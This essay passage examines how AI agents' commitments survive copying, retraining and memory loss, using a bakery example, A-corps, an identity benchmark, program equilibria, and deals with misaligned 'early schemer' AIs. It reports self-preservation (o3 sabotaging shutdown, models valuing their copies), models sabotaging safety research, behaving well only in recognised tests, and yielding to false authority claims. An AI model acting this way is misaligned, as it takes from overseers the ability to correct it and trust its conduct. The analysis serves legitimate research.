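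These writers all ask where a mind might be, which is a different question from who owes the bakery a report. A company can owe money without having a mind. An instance with a mind could still be a poor choice to owe the report, because it may stop running before Friday. The bakery needs the report to be owed by something it can find, that will still exist when the report is due, and that can do something about a failure.

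### Four changes to the agent

Suppose the consultancy makes 100 copies of the agent on Wednesday to speed up the work. Each has a record of agreeing to both terms, and none has a better claim to be the one that agreed. This hardly matters for the report, because the bakery needs only one report and any copy can deliver it. But every copy knows the secret. If each has a 1% chance of leaking it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If copies of one agent tend to fail in the same circumstances, as they may, a leak would be less likely overall, but anyone who found a trick that worked on one copy could use it on the rest. So the duty of secrecy has to bind every copy, and the consultancy should answer for them all because it chose to make them.

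After retraining, the new version of the model has the transcript, so it can probably finish the report, and if it can't, the bakery can fairly ask the consultancy for one. Because the new version knows the secret, it should also keep it, whether or not it is the mind that promised to. But if the developer trained the model on the conversation, an instance with no record of the promise might reveal parts of the report to a stranger. The developer promised the bakery nothing, so the consultancy has to keep the conversation from the developer or get the developer to accept the same duty.

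Changing an agent's persona doesn't change its weights or memory. If the consultancy rewrites the agent's instructions so that a discreet analyst becomes a chatty salesman, the agent can still finish the report, though it may be more likely to talk about it. The salesman is still bound by the promise the agent made as an analyst. Otherwise, the consultancy could cancel any agreement by editing a paragraph of instructions, and persona drift could cancel one without anybody deciding to.

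If the consultancy erases the agent's memory, the agent no longer knows that it owes anyone a report, and the consultancy has to tell it or do the work some other way. The agent also forgets the secret it promised to keep, but it could later take a job from a journalist, work out from public records which shops are losing money, and publish the answer without knowing about the promise. Someone has to keep a record of the promise outside the agent's memory, like the notebook that would help a woman with several alters. The record should tell the agent which subjects to avoid without revealing the secret.

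### Why anyone would need to count AI agents

The bakery can turn to the consultancy after any of these changes, and for one report that may be enough. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) call this kind of link between an AI's actions and a human who can answer for them "thin identity". They also want "thick identity", which sorts AI agents into lasting units, each with coherent goals.

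In one thought experiment, a householder in 2030 lets Claude improve a slow internet connection. Claude makes seventeen copies of itself, consults a service based on GPT-7 and sends out a group of cheap Qwen agents. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the house's internet connection has been using a defence contractor's network. The Qwen agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the version of Claude that approved the connection. Even thin identity would be hard to establish in this case.

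Arbel and colleagues think thin identity would not be enough, because the people who use agents often can't foresee or supervise what the agents do. When a shop assistant attacks someone, the law can punish the assistant as well as the employer, because the assistant can most easily prevent the attack. AI agents already change their plans in response to costs and obstacles, so penalties might influence them too, whether or not they are conscious.

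But a penalty has to fall on the right agent. Arbel and colleagues describe identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always gets the blame for what Betty does and Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishment won't deter Betty. If each twin is content as long as either of them gets what she wants, punishing only one won't deter them, and the law has to treat them as a single agent. Similarly, shutting down the copy that leaked the bakery's report would achieve little if the other 99 shared its goals and carried on.

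Their solution is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp. Humans would own it, AI systems would run it, and it could hold property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. It could act only through a secure digital key. Whichever AI held the key could give other AIs narrower permissions, such as reading certain files or spending up to $100. The bakery would check the A-corp's signature on the agreement and wouldn't have to know how many agents were behind it. If the consultancy replaced all the agents on Wednesday, the A-corp would still owe the report.

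Arbel and colleagues expect thick identity to develop without anyone having to solve the philosophical puzzles. The AIs in charge need the A-corp's money and computing power to achieve anything, so they have reason to share control only with AIs whose goals match theirs. A-corps that choose badly will waste their resources and go out of business. Those that survive should behave like agents that have coherent goals and care about losing a lawsuit.

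Nobody has yet shown that this would work, and the bakery should ask how much the A-corp owns. If the A-corp has 20,000 euros and a leak would cost the bakery 500,000, the bakery could recover only 4% of its loss. The A-corp would also have no more to lose from that leak than from one that cost the bakery 20,000. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, under which owners normally risk only what they have invested, but courts can make owners pay when they have given a company too little money for its business. The theory also assumes that the AIs in charge have long-term goals, because an AI that cares only about finishing its current task has little to lose if its A-corp later goes bankrupt.

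### What firms and states can teach us

An ordinary company can outlast all its employees, managers and shareholders. If a human consultant had promised the report and then resigned on Wednesday, her firm would have to find someone else to write it. States keep their obligations through greater upheavals, and few lenders think that a change of government cancels a nation's debts. The Bolsheviks refused in 1918 to pay the tsar's foreign debts, but the creditors didn't give up, and in the 1990s Russia agreed to pay France 400 million dollars to settle French claims.

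These obligations last because someone keeps the files, someone has authority to pay, and courts or future lenders can penalize nonpayment, not because the firm or the state has a stable character. A customer who stops trusting a company after ruthless new owners take over can still hold it to every contract it has signed. An AI agent's commitments could last in the same way if people built similar arrangements around it.

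The comparison works less well for the secret. A consultant who resigns still knows the bakery's figures, so firms ask employees to sign confidentiality agreements that continue after they leave. If someone took a copy of the agent out of the A-corp, the copy would know the figures too, but the bakery could not sue it, because it would have no legal existence or property of its own. The A-corp can promise to guard its copies and to pay if one escapes, but it can't make the escaped copy keep the secret.

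### Writing an agent's commitments down

Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Identity Is More Than Recall*, tested how well agents follow an "identity contract", a written account of who they are and what they have undertaken. It covers an agent's name and origins, its mission and lasting commitments, its values and their order of priority, its work habits, and who may change the contract.

The benchmark, PAI-Bench, used sixteen invented identities and three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. For each combination, the researchers installed the contract once, in a file that the agent reloaded at the start of every conversation. They then sent 32 tests, each in a fresh conversation, and collected 1,536 responses. The agents were rather like the bakery's agent after it has lost its memory but kept its notebook. In some tests, the agent had to give a single fact. In others, it had to make a decision that followed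 from its values, or resist someone who falsely claimed the authority to change its identity.

The agents could recall facts about themselves but often left them out unless the question called for them. All 48 combinations of identity and model could name the agent's "direct parent", the identity it came from, when asked directly. Only one named the parent when the researchers asked the agents to say in four sentences who they were, where they came from, what they were for and how they addressed their human collaborator. In a follow-up with eight identities, the researchers asked for each item explicitly, and the number of self-descriptions that included the agent's name, its parent and the right form of address rose from none to seven.

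GPT-6 Astra graded the main tests. The table gives the lowest and highest average scores across the three models and two sets of identities.

| What the tests measured | Range of average scores |
|---|---|
| Recalling the contract | 71–80% |
| Acting on its values and habits | 56–83% |
| Resisting false claims and pressure | 53–70% |
| Handling changes to the contract | 52–89% |

The third row should worry the bakery most, because a rival's easiest way to get the report might be to tell the agent that the bakery has released it from its promise. More encouragingly, in 48 of the tests the agents received invented private information, and they never repeated it in their replies. But a single request can't show how an agent would behave under persistent pressure.

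The grades are uncertain. When Claude Opus 5 regraded half of the responses, its average was 12.5 percentage points lower than Astra's, and the two gave exactly the same grade only 48% of the time. The researchers also collected only one answer to each test from each combination. Genuine changes to the contract came in system messages and false ones in users' messages, so an agent could pass by noticing where a message came from, without checking anyone's credentials.

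Zhao and Zhao acknowledge that they compared agents set up separately and did not follow any agent through a move to a new model or host. They suggest running the same tests before and after such a move. The bakery would need those results, because evidence that three agents each follow a contract fairly well doesn't show what happens to one agent's commitments when its developer replaces the model.

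### Programs that read each other's code

Two computer programs may be able to cooperate without any of these records and tests, if each can read the other's code before it acts. Take the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 for a lone defector whose partner gets 0. Suppose that each player, instead of choosing directly, submits a program, which reads the other program and then makes the choice. Consider a program with this rule:

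If the other program's text is identical to mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.

If both players submit this program, the two copies cooperate and each player gets 3. If you submit a different program in the hope of getting 5, your opponent's program detects that the texts differ and defects, so you get 1 at most. Neither player can gain by switching programs, so the pair is in equilibrium, which the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz named a program equilibrium in 2004. The programs cooperate in a single round, although they have no shared past and nothing to gain from each other later. They can read each other's dispositions, which Gauthier's cooperators had to guess.

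This rule is fragile, because one extra space in the other program's text is enough to make it defect. Caspar Oesterheld has proposed a more forgiving program. It cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5%. Otherwise it simulates what the other program would do against it, and does the same. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually, after 20 runs on average, one cooperates outright and all the others copy it. A program that always defects gets 5 the 5% of the time that this one cooperates outright, and 1 the rest of the time. Its average is 1.2, far less than the 3 it could get by cooperating.

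All this depends on the other player running the program it has shown you. A cheat could show you the cooperative program and run one that defects. Let v be the chance that your partner's program is the one you have read. If you cooperate, your average payoff is 3v, because you get nothing from a cheat. If you defect, an honest partner's program sees this and defects as well, so you get 1 either way. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile if v is above one third. But if a cheat would cost you 20, you need

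3v − 20(1 − v) > 1,

so v has to be above about 91%. In the bakery's case, where a leak could be ruinous, a vague assurance about which program is running would not be enough.

Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung's *AI Identity* (2026) describes how far present methods are from giving that assurance. A digital certificate can show that a trusted process is running, but not what the process will do next. A developer's description of a model doesn't prove that the deployed model is the one described. Many organisations can't tell their agents apart. In one set of figures the paper cites, only 21.9% of organisations gave agents identities of their own, while 45.6% ran them on shared access keys. If the bakery's report leaked from an organisation that used shared keys, the organisation's records might not show which agent was responsible.

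Even if the bakery could verify which model was running, it couldn't read the model's intentions from its weights the way one program can read another's rule, because there are billions of weights and researchers understand only a little of what they do. The same model can also give different responses to the same request. The bakery could instead run a copy of the agent in a simulated deal, as Oesterheld's program would, but a language model may recognise the simulation and behave well only during it.

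Simple code can still help with part of the agreement. The bakery could place its payment with a short program that anyone can read and that releases the money when the report arrives. But no such program can detect whether the agent has also sent the report to someone else.

### Making bargains with AI systems

People might also want to make promises to AI systems. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that, under present law, humans and very capable AIs would probably find themselves in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would do best by permanently disempowering or destroying the other, even though the conflict would badly harm both. They propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and bring claims in court, as companies can. An AI with these rights would have something to lose, and each side could gain more from continued trade than from an attack.

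Some people would rather give AIs rights that protect their wellbeing, such as a right not to suffer. According to a commentary published by LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, such rights would not make people safer, because humans can't credibly promise to respect them. A government that ignores an AI's suffering could also violate its property rights by emptying its bank account, but if people gained from trading with the AI, they would then lose that trade. As in any repeated game, this protects both sides only while each still needs the other. The AI would have less reason to keep its contracts if it could do without human customers, as would people if they found a cheaper AI.

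Other proposals don't require new rights. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* is about AIs that secretly work against their developers. Its co-author Buck (2025) accepts in *Linkpost* that an AI powerful enough to take over probably wouldn't want a deal. But a weaker one might have no better option, and might reveal its misalignment in return for payment. In an example from *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, a developer has stopped using such a model and asks it to point out where its instances sabotaged safety research. In exchange, the developer promises it some resources to spend later.

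Doubt about the promise can make such a deal impossible. Suppose the information is worth 15 to the developer, and the AI won't give it up for less than 10. If the AI is sure that the developer will pay, any price between 10 and 15 suits both of them. If it thinks the chance of payment is only one half, it will want at least 20, which is more than the information is worth to the developer. They can agree only if the AI thinks the chance of payment is at least two thirds.

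AIs have good reasons to doubt promises made to them. Developers can control nearly everything a model learns about its situation, and researchers can give models false beliefs by training them on tens of thousands of invented documents. The taxonomy mentions an experiment in which Claude could accept a deal for admitting that it objected to one of Anthropic's policies. If Claude had suspected that the offer was a test that would end in its retraining, it might have kept quiet. An AI also can't normally enforce a contract, and people can close a bank account opened for it.

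A developer could adopt a policy of honesty towards its models, at least about deals. But it will still want to deceive them in some safety tests, and a model that knows this can't easily tell an honest offer from a test. A special phrase reserved for true statements might help, but the developer could also train the model to accept a fake one. The taxonomy suggests restricting some research into implanting false beliefs, but notes that important tests may depend on it. A more promising option it describes is payment that the AI can verify at once and nobody can take back, which would require less trust.

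Deals also work better for people when they can check what the AI provides. A developer can check evidence of past sabotage soon after getting it, but it can't easily check a promise never to attempt a takeover. *A taxonomy of barriers* doesn't require the AI to have consistent goals or much understanding of promises. For the simplest deals, the AI only needs to behave better when people offer a deal and be sensitive to whether they keep it. Such a deal would be closer to reliance on an incentive than to trust.

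Bargaining with AIs also raises moral and political objections. One reader of the taxonomy objected that technology companies have no authority to negotiate for humanity, and its author agreed. Some AIs might want things that cost almost nothing to provide, and it could be wrong to make them bargain for those things. Others might have cruel aims, and paying them would help them achieve those aims.

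### Can a developer owe a promise to a successor?

Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its models, partly because some models try to avoid being shut down. Arbel and colleagues argue that such a commitment can persuade an AI to accept shutdown only if what the company preserves shares the AI's goals. If those goals belong to one conversation and its memory, the AI may not care whether the weights alone are preserved.

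Some evidence suggests that the existence of copies matters to models. Palisade Research found that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged an attempt to shut it down in 79 of 100 initial trials. When the researchers told models that the computer held their only copy, those that had already resisted shutdown resisted more. Arbel and colleagues take this to suggest that some models care about their copies, though a model may also have learned from fiction how a character should react to such news.

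A copy with the same goals is a fairly easy case, but a retrained successor may want something else. Suppose a developer promises an AI that it will give a million dollars in five years to improve the lives of farm animals, and in return the AI reveals what it knows. A year later, the developer retrains the AI, and the new version has no interest in animals and says the developer can keep the money. The Russian's wife faced a similar problem when her husband lost his ideals and asked her to break her promise. But here the developer caused the change, and if it could cancel its promises by retraining the AIs it made them to, no AI would have reason to accept them.

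The developer could follow Parfit's suggestion and promise to help the AI and all its later selves. The successor might then be owed that help, but the first AI wouldn't get what it had bargained for. It would be better to make the promise about the animals and to say that no later version of the AI can cancel it. The developer could also pay the million dollars at once to an independent foundation that must spend it on the animals' welfare. Nobody would then have to decide whether the retrained model was the same AI, though the first AI would have to trust the people who ran the foundation.
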